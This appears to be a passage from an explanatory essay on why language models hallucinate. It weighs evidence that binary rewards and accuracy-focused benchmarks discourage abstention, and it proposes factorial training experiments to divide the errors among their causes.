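The results that the incentive explanation predicts come from experiments in which researchers changed the training reward, so they are good evidence of causation. Most of the results that are only consistent with it come from finished models, where several causes act at once.

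The wider claim about benchmarks is harder to test because it is consistent with more of the entries in the table. If developers chose answer-only fine-tuning examples because those raised accuracy scores, and the examples made the model abstain less, then accuracy-based evaluation would be an indirect cause. The same could be true of any habit that doesn't lower accuracy, so the claim can't be tested from a model's behaviour alone.

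### Dividing the total

None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes to a model's hallucinations. The reward experiments come closest, but their estimates depend on whether the binary reward is compared with the model before training or with the ternary reward. When Llama answered without documents in *TruthRL*, training with the binary reward raised its error rate by 12 points from 45%, leaving it 41 points higher than training with the ternary reward did. On Natural Questions, the binary reward lowered Llama's errors, but the ternary reward lowered them much further. The incentive can therefore explain much of why errors remain after training even if it explains little of why they first appeared, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues argue.

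Properly dividing the hallucination among its causes would require an experiment that varies several of them together. Researchers could train eight copies of one large base model, one for each combination of three choices: whether the fine-tuning examples include abstentions, whether the reward is binary or ternary, and whether preference training penalizes unsupported claims. They would then test each copy with and without search to measure the effect of missing facts.

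Before any of this training, researchers would also need to estimate which facts the model has and how well it recognizes when it lacks one. Repeated sampling, multiple-choice versions of each question and internal probes could all help. Repeating these measurements after training would show whether a reward had changed the model's knowledge, its ability to recognize gaps in that knowledge, or only its readiness to answer.

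The reward and the training examples would probably interact. Suppose a copy of the model trained with answer-only examples and a binary reward gives 50 wrong answers per hundred questions. Changing only the reward might lower this to 40, because the model rarely abstains and so training has few abstentions to reinforce. Changing only the examples might lower it to 45, because the binary reward then removes the abstentions they taught. Changing both might lower it to 20. The reward would then account for 10 wrong answers if the researchers changed it first and 25 if they changed it second. Averaging over the two orders gives 17.5 for the reward and 12.5 for the examples, which add up to the full reduction of 30.

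That experiment would measure only the effect of rewards. To measure the effect of benchmarks, researchers could train several dozen candidate models with different recipes and have development teams each choose one for release. They would give some teams only accuracy scores and others a score that penalizes errors. Comparing the error rates of the two groups' chosen models would give an estimate of how many errors selecting for accuracy adds. The experiment would also show whether teams given only accuracy scores look at other evidence before choosing.
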